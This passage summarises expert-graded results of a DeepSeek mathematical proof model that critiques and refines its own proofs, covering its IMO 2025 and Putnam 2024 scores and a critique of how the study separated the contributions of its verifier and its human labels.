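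In the tests that used the most computation, the model began with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 analyses of each proof, then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. The experts judged that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human participant scored 90. Because experts did the marking, these results are much stronger evidence than the comparisons marked by DeepSeek's own verifier. When the model couldn't fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real gaps in its proof.

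These results show that one large model can learn to find serious faults in its own proofs and use what it finds to write better ones. They came from a combination of a trained judge, expert labels and a great deal of computation, and Shao and colleagues don't report what each contributed. A second run with the verifier frozen after the last human labels would have shown whether the automatic labels raised the model's limit or only allowed the model to reach it.
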